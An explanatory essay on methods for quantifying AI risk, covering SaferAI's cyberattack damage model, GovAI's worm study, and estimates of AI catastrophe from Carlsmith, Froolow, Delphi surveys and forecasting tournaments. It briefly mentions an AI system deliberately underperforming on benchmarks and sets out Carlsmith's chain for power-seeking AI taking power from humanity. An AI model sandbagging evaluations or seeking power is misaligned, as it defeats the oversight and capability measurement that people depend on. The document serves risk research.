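In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI published a method for estimating how much damage attackers could do with AI systems, and applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. The method takes base rates from past incidents, uses benchmark scores to track how capable AI systems have become, and relies on experts to estimate what each score would mean for attackers.

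### From attackers to expected damage

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, treat the expected damage from one kind of attack as a product of four factors:

$$\text{yearly damage} = \text{actors} \times \text{attempts per actor} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}$$

The table shows an invented example in which AI raises all four.

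| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 150 | 1.5 | 29% |
| Attempts per group each year | 20 | 22 | 1.1 | 7% |
| Chance of success | 5% | 10% | 2 | 50% |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $600,000 | 1.2 | 13% |
| Expected yearly damage | $50 million | $198 million | 3.96 | |

Expected damage nearly quadruples, although only one factor doubles and the others rise by half or less. The last column is a Shapley attribution. Because the factors multiply, each factor's share is the logarithm of its ratio divided by the logarithm of the total ratio.

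Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, combined types of attacker, target and attack into nine scenarios, from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to espionage by the most capable states. They favoured attacks that have been common in the past and left out those where they expected AI to make a negligible difference. The number of scenarios in which AI helps attackers is therefore a poor guide to its effect on cyberattacks in general.

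Each scenario starts from a baseline without AI. The base rates came from news reports, government agencies, police and security companies, and mostly covered the previous two or three years. Murray and colleagues argue that AI was too weak in that period to matter much. In May 2024, for instance, GPT-4o could solve only 12.5% of the tasks in one security benchmark. But if some of the recorded attacks involved AI, an expert who applies AI's full effect to the baseline counts part of that effect twice.

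Public data on how often attempts fail are also rare, because attackers publicise little apart from their successes and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. SaferAI therefore had a cybersecurity expert review each baseline. To test one reviewer, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, along with their explanations, and he objected to all three. That is a good sign, but planted errors may be easier to spot than mistakes the reviewer shares with the people who built the model.

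### From benchmark scores to estimates

Experts then estimated how each factor would change with AI. Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks to describe an AI system's capabilities: Cybench, which has 40 tasks from security competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 tasks taken from real software flaws. They ranked each benchmark's tasks by difficulty and picked five. For each one, they asked experts to suppose it was the hardest task an AI system could reliably solve, and to estimate how likely attackers using that system would be to succeed at a given step.

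The benchmarks are only a rough guide to what attackers could do. For example, neither tests how well an AI system deceives people, although several scenarios depend on that.

The answers link risk to scores instead of dates, so a forecaster needs a trend to estimate when AI will reach a given score. The model can also use a probability for each score. Suppose expected damage is $100 million at today's score and $300 million at a higher one, and the trend gives a 40% chance of reaching the higher score by next year. The forecast for next year is then 0.6 × $100 million + 0.4 × $300 million, or $180 million.

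Few people know both AI and cybersecurity well. SaferAI approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. They followed the IDEA protocol, with superforecasters leading the discussion between the two rounds. The panel covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, in which criminals lock or steal data and demand payment. Even so, each expert had to make 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of capability, and give a range and reasons for every estimate.

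The experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. One expert's figure for AI-assisted attacks was a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert had ignored the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for one factor at every level of AI capability.

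### Simulated experts

For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues estimated AI's effect using only a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered as five imaginary cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. They compared its answers with those of human experts on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower.

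Multiplication makes such differences larger. If the simulated experts gave half the human figure for each of actors, attempts and damage, their total would be an eighth of the human total. In the study, the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. A few very high values pull up the human average, so one or two experts may account for much of the gap. No outcomes are available yet to show which group is more accurate.

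Five imaginary experts also provide much less information than five real ones, because their errors are probably highly correlated. Their answers varied less than the humans' did, and a second round of estimates did not noticeably improve them, as one would expect if the imaginary experts had no separate evidence to share. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues report that the language model's estimates from the two benchmarks were within 3.6 percentage points of each other. That shows consistency, but the model could have made the same mistake both times.

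### Findings from the nine scenarios

In seven of the nine scenarios, AI with October 2025 capabilities raises expected damage above the baseline. The largest relative increase is for amateurs sending fraudulent emails. AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks would raise the risk further. Murray and colleagues found no single factor that drives the increase across all the scenarios, but the number of attempts per actor is never the largest contributor. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

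Expected damage falls in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall comes from the shape of their estimates. For quantities, the model uses a distribution with a mean of

$$\frac{a+4m+b}{6}$$

where $m$ is the most likely value and $a$ and $b$ are the lowest and highest possible ones. Suppose the baseline damage from an attack is most likely $1 million but could be anywhere from $0.5 million to $10 million. The mean is $2.4 million. If a simulated expert raises the most likely value to $1.2 million but gives a range of only $0.5 million to $2 million, the mean falls to $1.2 million. The calculated damage halves, although the expert thinks that a typical attack has become more harmful.

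According to Murray and colleagues, the simulated experts often gave much narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline's, so the falls in these two scenarios are weak evidence that AI hinders such attackers.

### How the model handles overlap

An attack succeeds only if every step in a chain succeeds, and SaferAI leaves out any step whose failure is already counted elsewhere. For instance, if criminals fail to prepare an attack, they never launch it, so the number of attempts already reflects that failure. If preparation fails 30% of the time, including it as a step would count the failure twice and lower the estimated damage by a further 30%. The drawback is that AI may also improve the quality of the preparation, and experts have to remember to include that benefit in their estimates for other steps.

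For the remaining steps, experts estimated each step's probability of success, assuming that the previous step had succeeded and that the AI had a certain benchmark score. In SaferAI's Bayesian network, the score is a common parent of the steps. Stronger AI makes every step more likely to succeed, so the steps tend to succeed or fail together. Conditioning on the score removes this source of correlation.

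Conditioning on the previous step alone is a shortcut, because the chain rule requires conditioning on all the earlier steps. Murray and colleagues argue that the shortcut is enough because the attack fails if any step fails. That is true when attackers can reach a step only by succeeding at all the earlier ones. But Murray and colleagues add that the order of the calculation need not match the order of the attack, and when the two differ, the shortcut can miss some of the dependence. For the office building with six steps and one unreliable consultant, the shortcut gives a 17% chance of opening on time, while the correct answer is 27% and assuming independence gives 12%.

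The experts' estimates for different factors are also correlated, since an expert who expects AI to help attackers a lot with one factor may expect the same for the others. SaferAI's simulation preserves this correlation by picking an expert at random, drawing a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplying the values. Repeating this many times produces a mixture of the experts' views.

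Suppose one expert thinks AI will leave all four factors unchanged and another thinks it will triple each of them. If the simulation uses one expert's estimates for all four factors in each draw, total damage either stays the same or rises by a factor of 81, for an average factor of 41. If it picks an expert separately for each factor, the average is only 16, and most draws combine the two views in a way that neither expert believes.

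### What the model still treats as independent

Within one expert's draw, the model treats the errors in different factors as independent, but an expert who underestimates how many people AI will enable to attack may well also underestimate the damage they will do. The model also ignores any link between the number of attackers and their chance of success, although Murray and colleagues acknowledge that more people will probably attack if attacks work. Suppose there is an equal chance of 50 groups with a 5% success rate or 150 groups with a 15% success rate. If each group attacks once, the expected number of successes is 12.5, whereas multiplying the average number of groups by the average success rate gives 10.

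Assuming independence can also overstate the risk. When attackers can try two routes and need only one to work, the model treats the routes as independent, so two routes with a 30% chance each give a 51% chance of success. If the same defences block both routes, the true figure is closer to 30%.

Copulas could represent some of these links, but SaferAI left them out to keep the model simple. It later explained that experts would have to estimate more numbers, and that errors in the correlations might outweigh the benefit. Linking all ten factors in the ransomware scenario would require experts to estimate 45 correlations, when each was already giving 50 estimates. Adding a common parent, such as how well the target defends itself, would require far fewer additional estimates.

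One common cause could affect all nine scenarios. If testers fail to draw out everything an AI system can do, or if the system deliberately underperforms, its benchmark scores will be too low and so will every risk estimate that uses them. Murray and colleagues expect the probability of this would influence the results more than any other number in the model.

### The case for asking about total damage

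Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, suggested in 2026 that SaferAI would get better estimates by describing an AI system to cybersecurity experts and asking them directly for the median yearly damage. Experts may know much more about a system than how it scores on benchmarks. They could also account for feedback effects that SaferAI's model omits. Profitable attacks attract more attackers, heavy losses push companies to improve their defences, and criminals may already have hit the easiest targets.

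Such feedbacks could raise or lower the estimate. In the invented example, AI raised expected damage to $198 million. If high profits also doubled the number of groups from 150 to 300, the figure would be $396 million. If better defences instead cut the success rate from 10% to 6%, it would be $119 million.

SaferAI's method can partly account for the first effect, because an expert who estimates the number of attackers can consider how profitable attacks have become. But that estimate does not change when the model's success probability changes. The method also holds defences fixed, which Murray and colleagues justify by arguing that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders.

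SaferAI replied to Roger that experts find narrow questions easier and agree on them more readily, whereas experts asked for a total might each imagine a different scenario. It cited older research in which breaking a question into parts improved the estimates, but admitted that recombining the parts might undo the improvement. SaferAI also wants to know where the risk comes from, which a single total cannot show.

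Roger thought that experts' agreement on narrow questions was a bad reason to prefer those questions. If experts agree on every part but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together, and the organisers have hidden this by choosing one structure. Similarly, in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters' inputs implied a far higher chance of transformative AI than their direct answers did. Roger would use estimates of the parts as evidence for an overall judgement. Asking the same experts for both the parts and the total would be a good way to learn more, and SaferAI agreed that a comparison would be interesting.

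### GovAI's study of computer worms

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers only worms that destroy or lock data. Worms are programs that spread between computers on their own. Halstead and Righetti estimate that two such worms in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about $1 billion and $10 billion in damage, respectively.

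Both worms used tools that had leaked from the US National Security Agency in April of that year. Because they shared this cause, they count as little more than one event in estimating how often such attacks happen. They are better evidence of what holds attackers back. Individual hackers regularly launched worms between 1998 and 2005, before security improved, which suggests that many people would be willing to do so again. Halstead and Righetti conclude that the main obstacle is developing tools as powerful as the leaked ones.

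Their model breaks the risk down into how capable attackers are, how willing they are, and how much damage they would do. They also surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, and 17 to 21 people responded in each wave. Respondents compared a world without further AI progress with one in which AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop such tools within three months. In the default scenario, anyone could download the AI, and it had no safeguards.

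| Quantity | Method | Effect of the AI capability |
|---|---|---|
| Expected damage in a year from the first worm | Model | Rises by $1 billion to $10 billion |
| Chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion of damage in 2026 | Direct estimate | Roughly triples |
| Expected damage from all worms in 2026 | Direct estimate | Rises two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars |

The two damage estimates are not directly comparable, because only the direct estimate includes later worms. They are also not independent, because respondents had read an early version of the report before they answered. Some of their agreement with it may therefore come from shared evidence.

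Respondents broadly agreed with each other and the authors on the order of magnitude of the risk. They disagreed much more about its parts, especially how willing states are to launch worms and how capable mid-level attackers are. SaferAI had reported that its experts agreed more easily on narrow questions, so this result favours Roger's side of the argument. However, agreement on an order of magnitude is a loose standard, and reading the same report may have brought respondents' estimates of the total risk closer together.

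All these estimates assume that AI has the capability, so an overall forecast also needs the probability that AI will have it. The median expert expected the capability in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029, but both groups answered before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, which was much better at such tasks than earlier models. Halstead and Righetti now consider both forecasts conservative. They had not examined Mythos in depth, but found it hard to rule out that a freely downloadable model with similar ability and no safeguards would meet their definition.

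### Risk thresholds from Bayesian networks

AI companies' safety policies mostly set capability thresholds and require extra precautions once a model reaches one. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, object that these thresholds divide models into risky and safe with nothing in between, and rely on vague words such as "meaningful". They propose using a Bayesian network to calculate the probability that a risk is low, medium, high or intolerable. Its inputs would include test results, incident data and expert opinion. Society would still have to decide how much risk is intolerable.

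SaferAI designed its network mainly to calculate an attack's overall chance of success. The network can't show how success at one step changes the chance of success at another. Jackson and colleagues want a network that can update every probability when new evidence arrives. Such a network could show, for example, which capability, if it improved unexpectedly, would bring a model closest to a threshold. Building it would require estimating many more probabilities, often with little data.

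Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's opinion as a number of imaginary cases and adding real cases to them, as in the beta formula for base rates. Suppose an expert puts the success rate of a step in an attack at 20%, and the analyst gives this opinion the weight of ten cases, or two successes and eight failures. If records show 12 successes in 40 attempts, the estimate becomes 14/50, or 28%. If the opinion had the weight of 100 cases, the estimate would be 32/140, or 23%. If the expert's 20% already reflected those 40 attempts, adding them would count them twice.

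The proposal to set the weight by how confident the expert is seems risky. In SaferAI's study, experts far from the group's average had reason to be less sure and to give wider ranges. The correlation between an expert's distance from the average and the width of their range varied from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts hardly adjusted. Cooke's method sets weights by testing experts, which avoids relying on their own confidence but requires questions with known answers.

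Jackson and colleagues also list ways to test a network. One is to check whether its results match those of red teaming, in which specialists try to make an AI system behave harmfully. But they also propose red teaming as an input. A network's results will tend to match data it already includes, so the analyst should keep some red-teaming results back for the test.

SaferAI has not yet compared its estimates with data on real attacks, which would be a stronger test. One of its models predicts that ransomware attacks per group will rise substantially once AI can solve all of BountyBench. Murray and colleagues think the rise should be large enough for security companies to notice, so if they saw no rise, that would be evidence against the model. A rise would be harder to interpret, because AI capabilities and the number of attacks are both changing quickly.

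## Estimates of AI catastrophe

Records of cyberattacks may one day be good enough to test SaferAI's model, but there are no records of AI catastrophes to provide a base rate, so forecasters rely on arguments and expert opinion. Their estimates range from about 0.1% to 77%, partly because they combine their numbers in different ways.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) examined the argument that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. The argument concerns systems that can make and carry out plans, understand what they would gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

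| Premise | Probability given the earlier ones | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great harm, for example over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
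| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith called the result of about 5% "highly-unstable", and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. The notes he added to the report contain no new probabilities for the premises, but fairly small increases would be enough to produce a rise of that size. Raising each of the first five probabilities by 15% of its value, for instance from 40% to 46%, doubles the product.

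### Whether long chains understate the risk

The "multiple stage fallacy" is Yudkowsky's name for splitting an event into many steps, giving each a moderate probability, and trusting the small product. One reason the product may be too small, as with the office's six steps, is that people don't fully take the earlier steps into account when they judge the later ones. To judge Carlsmith's fifth premise, a forecaster has to imagine that AI systems have already sought power and done enormous damage. In that world, many reasons for expecting people to keep control would have failed. If the fourth premise should therefore get 80% instead of 65%, and the fifth 60% instead of 40%, the product rises from 5.1% to 9.5%.

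People may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises lowers the answer. A forecaster who never goes above 95% will give ten near-certain premises a joint probability of at most 60%. A catastrophe also may not require every premise to be true. Carlsmith notes that somebody might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, so the product of his probabilities is a lower bound for catastrophes of this kind. He thinks the bound is useful because he would be much less worried if any premise turned out to be false.

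The usual reply is that the product is right if each conditional probability is right. Some events do need many things to happen, and Carlsmith points out that asking for a single overall probability can hide this. He restated his argument with fewer premises, and again in terms of what would have to go well, and tried to make his estimates consistent across the versions. This reduces the effect of wording and of the number of steps, but it can't remove a bias that affects all his estimates equally.

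The objection also can't account for the largest disagreements. *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* multiplies three premises with probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95% to get 77%, and suggests that even this is too low because of the multiple stage fallacy. Even if Carlsmith had ignored the earlier premises every time he gave a number, the Fréchet bounds would still limit the probability of his whole chain to 40%, the probability of its least likely step. Most of the gap between 5% and 77% must therefore come from different views of the premises themselves, as *Comments* also concludes.

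### "Dissolving AI Risk"

Froolow, who has a background in health economics, made nearly the opposite complaint in the essay *Dissolving AI Risk*, arguing that estimates like these are too high because they ignore how uncertain people are about each step.

Froolow asked 42 readers of online communities that discuss AI risk to give probabilities for a modified version of Carlsmith's chain. Fourteen of them considered themselves at least marginally expert. The modified version assumed that somebody will build advanced AI, and it separated catastrophes caused by out-of-control AI from those in which AI does what people told it to do.

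A computer then built 5,000 simulated forecasts from the answers. For each step in a forecast, it picked a respondent at random and used that person's probability. It then multiplied the probabilities together. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had used the same technique in 2018 to study why we see no signs of alien civilizations.

Many of these forecasts were very low, because one low answer changes a product far more than one high answer does. Six steps at 60% each multiply to 4.7%. Replacing one of them with 10% cuts that to 0.8%, while replacing it with 100% raises it only to 7.8%. About half of the 5,000 forecasts were below 3%, and about 5% were at 50% or more. Froolow's headline estimate was the geometric mean of the forecasts, 1.6%, while the arithmetic mean was about 9.6%.

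Readers objected that the method assumes a person's answers to different steps are unrelated. Someone who thinks one step unlikely often thinks the others unlikely too. Among the reviewers of Carlsmith's report who supplied their own numbers, 13 of the 15 correlations between premises were positive, although there were only about ten reviewers. Froolow replied by multiplying each respondent's answers together and comparing the results.

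| How the forecasts were made | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Each step from a randomly chosen respondent | 1.6% | 9.6% |
| Every step from the same respondent | 2.3% | 17.3% |

Mixing respondents has the same effect that picking a different expert for each factor would have had in SaferAI's simulation. Suppose an optimist gives each of three steps a 20% chance and a pessimist gives each an 80% chance. Multiplying each person's answers gives 0.8% for the optimist and 51.2% for the pessimist. If a computer instead picks one of the two people at random for each step, six of the eight equally likely combinations include answers from both, and those six give 3.2% or 12.8%.

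| | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Optimist and pessimist mixed at each step | 6.9% | 12.5% |
| Each person's answers kept together | 8.4% | 26% |

Mixing answers halves the arithmetic mean because that average depends heavily on the highest forecasts, and a forecast is very high only when every step comes from the pessimist. That happens in half the cases when each forecaster's answers stay together, but in only one eighth when they are mixed. The geometric mean of the odds hardly changes, and the geometric mean of the probabilities would not change at all, since it depends only on the average logarithm of each step. Froolow's results follow the same pattern, although missing answers in the survey also account for some of the difference.

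Whether to keep each person's answers together or mix them with other people's depends on why a person's answers are correlated. Mixing removes some of the bias from people who are optimistic or pessimistic about every question, but it also breaks up answers that reflect a coherent view of how AI will develop. Keeping the answers together, as SaferAI did, seems the better default, because someone who expects AI to improve suddenly has good reason to be more worried at several steps.

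Switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean changes the answer by a factor of six or more, whereas mixing respondents changes it by a factor of only 1.4 or 1.8. Froolow interpreted the 5,000 forecasts as possible worlds with different levels of risk. On that interpretation, the overall chance of catastrophe is the arithmetic mean. If 5% of the worlds have a risk of at least 50%, those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points, so the overall chance can't be 1.6%.

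The geometric mean is easier to defend for pooling people's overall views, as Sevilla recommends. But each overall view should then come from one person, which gives 2.3%. Accepting 1.6% means applying a rule meant for overall views to a simulation that breaks those views up.

Froolow cared less about the 1.6% than about the spread around it, and recommended that funders spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low. The survey suggests that this research could start with whether people would fail to contain a misbehaving AI system, because that step accounts for almost all of the difference between the overall estimates of self-described experts and other respondents. The self-described experts put the chance of failure at about three in four, while the others gave roughly even odds.

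### Adding up 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) covers 24 risks, whereas Carlsmith's chain describes one kind of catastrophe. It reports a Delphi survey of 272 experts, held in three rounds from September to November 2025. For each risk in their own areas, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the following five years. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk. For 18 of the 24 risks, their average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 was at least 10%, assuming organizations and governments take no new precautions against AI risks.

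Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Intangible harms on the scale of a civilization also qualified, and MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives the collapse of democratic norms or of privacy as examples. This threshold is far lower than Carlsmith's, since a computer worm ten times as costly as NotPetya would meet it without killing anyone.

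If eighteen risks at 10% were independent, the chance that at least one of them happens would be $1-0.9^{18}$, or 85%. But the survey did not ask about the chance of at least one happening, and Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring a high joint probability from the separate figures, because the outcomes are probably correlated. The next table uses the same method as the earlier table of six accidents on a building site.

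| Correlation between any two risks | At least one of 18 risks at 10% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 85% |
| 0.1 | 65% |
| 0.2 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 30% |
| 1 | 10% |

Without information about how the risks are related, the answer could be anything from 10% to 100%. The actual ratings raise the lower limit somewhat.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 |
|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% |
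| People using AI for cyberattacks or weapons | 21.0% |
| AI concentrating power and wealth | 18.0% |
| Competition leading developers or states to release unsafe AI | 16.6% |
| AI spreading false information by accident | 12.8% |

These five risks have the highest average severity. Together they imply a 21.5% to 89.9% chance of at least one catastrophe. The chance is 63% if the risks are independent.

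Some of the categories can contain the same event, so their overlap goes beyond ordinary correlation. Saeri and colleagues say that AI help with making a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Competition does harm largely by making other risks on the list more likely. If a company rushed out an unsafe model to beat a rival and somebody used it to make a biological weapon, one attack could count under all three headings.

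The risks also share a source, because a single AI system can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons development. A failure to secure it could therefore contribute to several catastrophes. Saeri and colleagues add that the two groups the experts held most responsible for prevention, AI developers and governments, could weaken together. Developers under competitive pressure may push for weaker regulation, which would reduce government oversight while the developers' own safeguards are failing.

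A future survey could avoid most of the overlap problem by asking each expert for the chance that at least one AI catastrophe happens, and then for the chance that it would fall under more than one category. Assuming a correlation between the categories afterwards is a poor substitute, because there are no past AI catastrophes to estimate it from.

The 10% figures are arithmetic means, which a few worried people can raise. If one expert in five said 42% and the rest said 2%, the mean would be 10% although most experts considered the risk small. Saeri and colleagues report sharp disagreement about the probability of catastrophic outcomes. They also note that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually concerned, especially about their own specialities, and that a small change in the definition of catastrophe could move a risk above or below 10%.

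Assuming pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the experts lowered their estimates to 7% for a catastrophe caused by competition and 12% for one caused by weapons and cyberattacks. Every risk stayed at 5% or more. The reductions can't simply be added up either, because one measure, such as protecting a model from theft, could reduce several risks at once.

### The tournament and the later collaboration

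The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced much lower numbers, partly because its threshold for a catastrophe was much higher. Saeri and colleagues report that threshold as 800 million deaths and the tournament's estimates for AI as 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Both sets of figures could be right, because a loss of $100 billion is far easier to cause than the deaths of a tenth of humanity.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) reports that the tournament's median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance of human extinction caused by AI by 2100, while the experts' median was about 3%. The odds differ by a factor of about eight, and definitions can't explain the disagreement because both groups answered the same question.

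Agreement inside either group would be weak evidence if its members had relied on the same earlier estimates. Published estimates overlap heavily. When Froolow searched two forums for models of AI catastrophe with explicit steps and probabilities, all eleven he found used Carlsmith's structure: Carlsmith's own report and ten reviews of it with different numbers. Forecasters who read all eleven would see several opinions about the premises but only one view of which premises matter. Carlsmith acknowledges a similar problem in his own case, since most of the people he talks to most about the subject already worry about it, and he found it hard to correct for that.

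The Forecasting Research Institute later ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Lohn reports that a concerned group gave a 25% chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 and a sceptical group gave 0.1%. The arithmetic mean of those figures is 12.6%, and the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 1.8%. As in Froolow's survey, the choice of average changes the answer by a factor of about seven, and averaging cannot determine which group is right.

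The groups seemed to disagree about what counts as evidence. Concerned participants pointed to past cases of more intelligent species driving less intelligent ones extinct, while sceptics relied on the observation that sweeping changes tend to be slow. In effect, the two groups took base rates from different reference classes. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. A sceptic who distrusts such arguments could accept Carlsmith's probability for each premise as a reasonable guess and still give little weight to their product.

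### Alternatives to a single probability

Lohn, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, argues that a single probability hides how much the forecaster doesn't know. He asks readers to imagine that they have seen three sides of a six-sided die, and that one has a star and two are blank. If the unseen sides are like the seen ones, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. But the one star seen supports a star with a strength of only 1/6, and up to four sides could have stars, since the three unseen sides might all have them.

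In the theory he recommends, 1/6 is the Belief in a star and 4/6 is its Plausibility. Belief measures the evidence for an outcome, and Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it. The gap between them is ignorance. If $C$ is the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe, $N$ the strength of the evidence against it, and $I$ the ignorance, the three add up to 1, and Lohn calculates the probability as

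$$p = \frac{C}{C+N}$$

The table shows that the same probability can describe very different states of knowledge.

| Forecaster | Evidence for ($C$, or Belief) | Evidence against ($N$) | Ignorance ($I$) | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned, well informed | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Concerned, mostly ignorant | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% |
| Sceptical | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% |

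The last two rows have the same Belief in catastrophe. Lohn uses them to show that the groups in the collaboration could have agreed about the evidence for catastrophe and disagreed only about the evidence against it. He doubts they did, given the arguments each side found persuasive, but nobody had asked them the questions that would settle it.

The formula for $p$ leaves out ignorance, so the 25% in the middle row rests on 0.2% of the evidence. A forecaster with a relevant base rate would apply it to the 99.8% that is unknown. If the base rate were 1%, for example, the result would be about 1% instead of 25%.

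Combining experts' judgements is no easier with these measures. If two experts are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe, the combined result depends on what they mean by the remaining 85% and 80%, and on which rule the analyst uses when their evidence conflicts.

| What the remaining 85% and 80% mean | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 32% | 100% |
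| Evidence against a catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evidence against a catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

In the bottom two rows, the weight on which the experts agree is 0.15 × 0.20 = 3% for a catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.80 = 68% for no catastrophe. The other 29% is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest to 100%, which gives 3/71, or 4.2%, for a catastrophe. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance.

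Multiplying the experts' odds also gives the 4.2%, but this is wrong if they share a base rate other than 50%. If they share a base rate of 10%, counting it only once gives 28%. Lohn says that both rules are meant for independent experts, and he recommends a form of logarithmic pooling for people who have read the same articles. With ordinary probabilities and equal weights, that is the geometric mean of odds, which gives about 17% here.

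It is still useful to ask for probabilities as well. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a loss of $100 billion. It is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 1%. A Belief of 0.05% and a Plausibility of 99.85% don't settle whether to buy it, because they allow for chances both above and below 1%. Plausibility is also a poor guide to priorities, because a danger nobody knows anything about has a Plausibility of 100%.

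Analysts have had more practice with probabilities than with Belief and Plausibility, and can test probabilities against outcomes with measures such as the Brier score, at least on questions that resolve. Lohn concedes that Belief and Plausibility may be less accurate, that the rules for combining them sometimes give paradoxical results, and that experts asked to estimate them are still trying to quantify the unknowable. A probability distribution can also express ignorance, though Lohn objects that its shape is rarely justified.

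He advises policymakers to keep asking how likely a catastrophe is, and to ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. An analyst who also asks what that evidence consists of can check whether several experts are citing the same argument.
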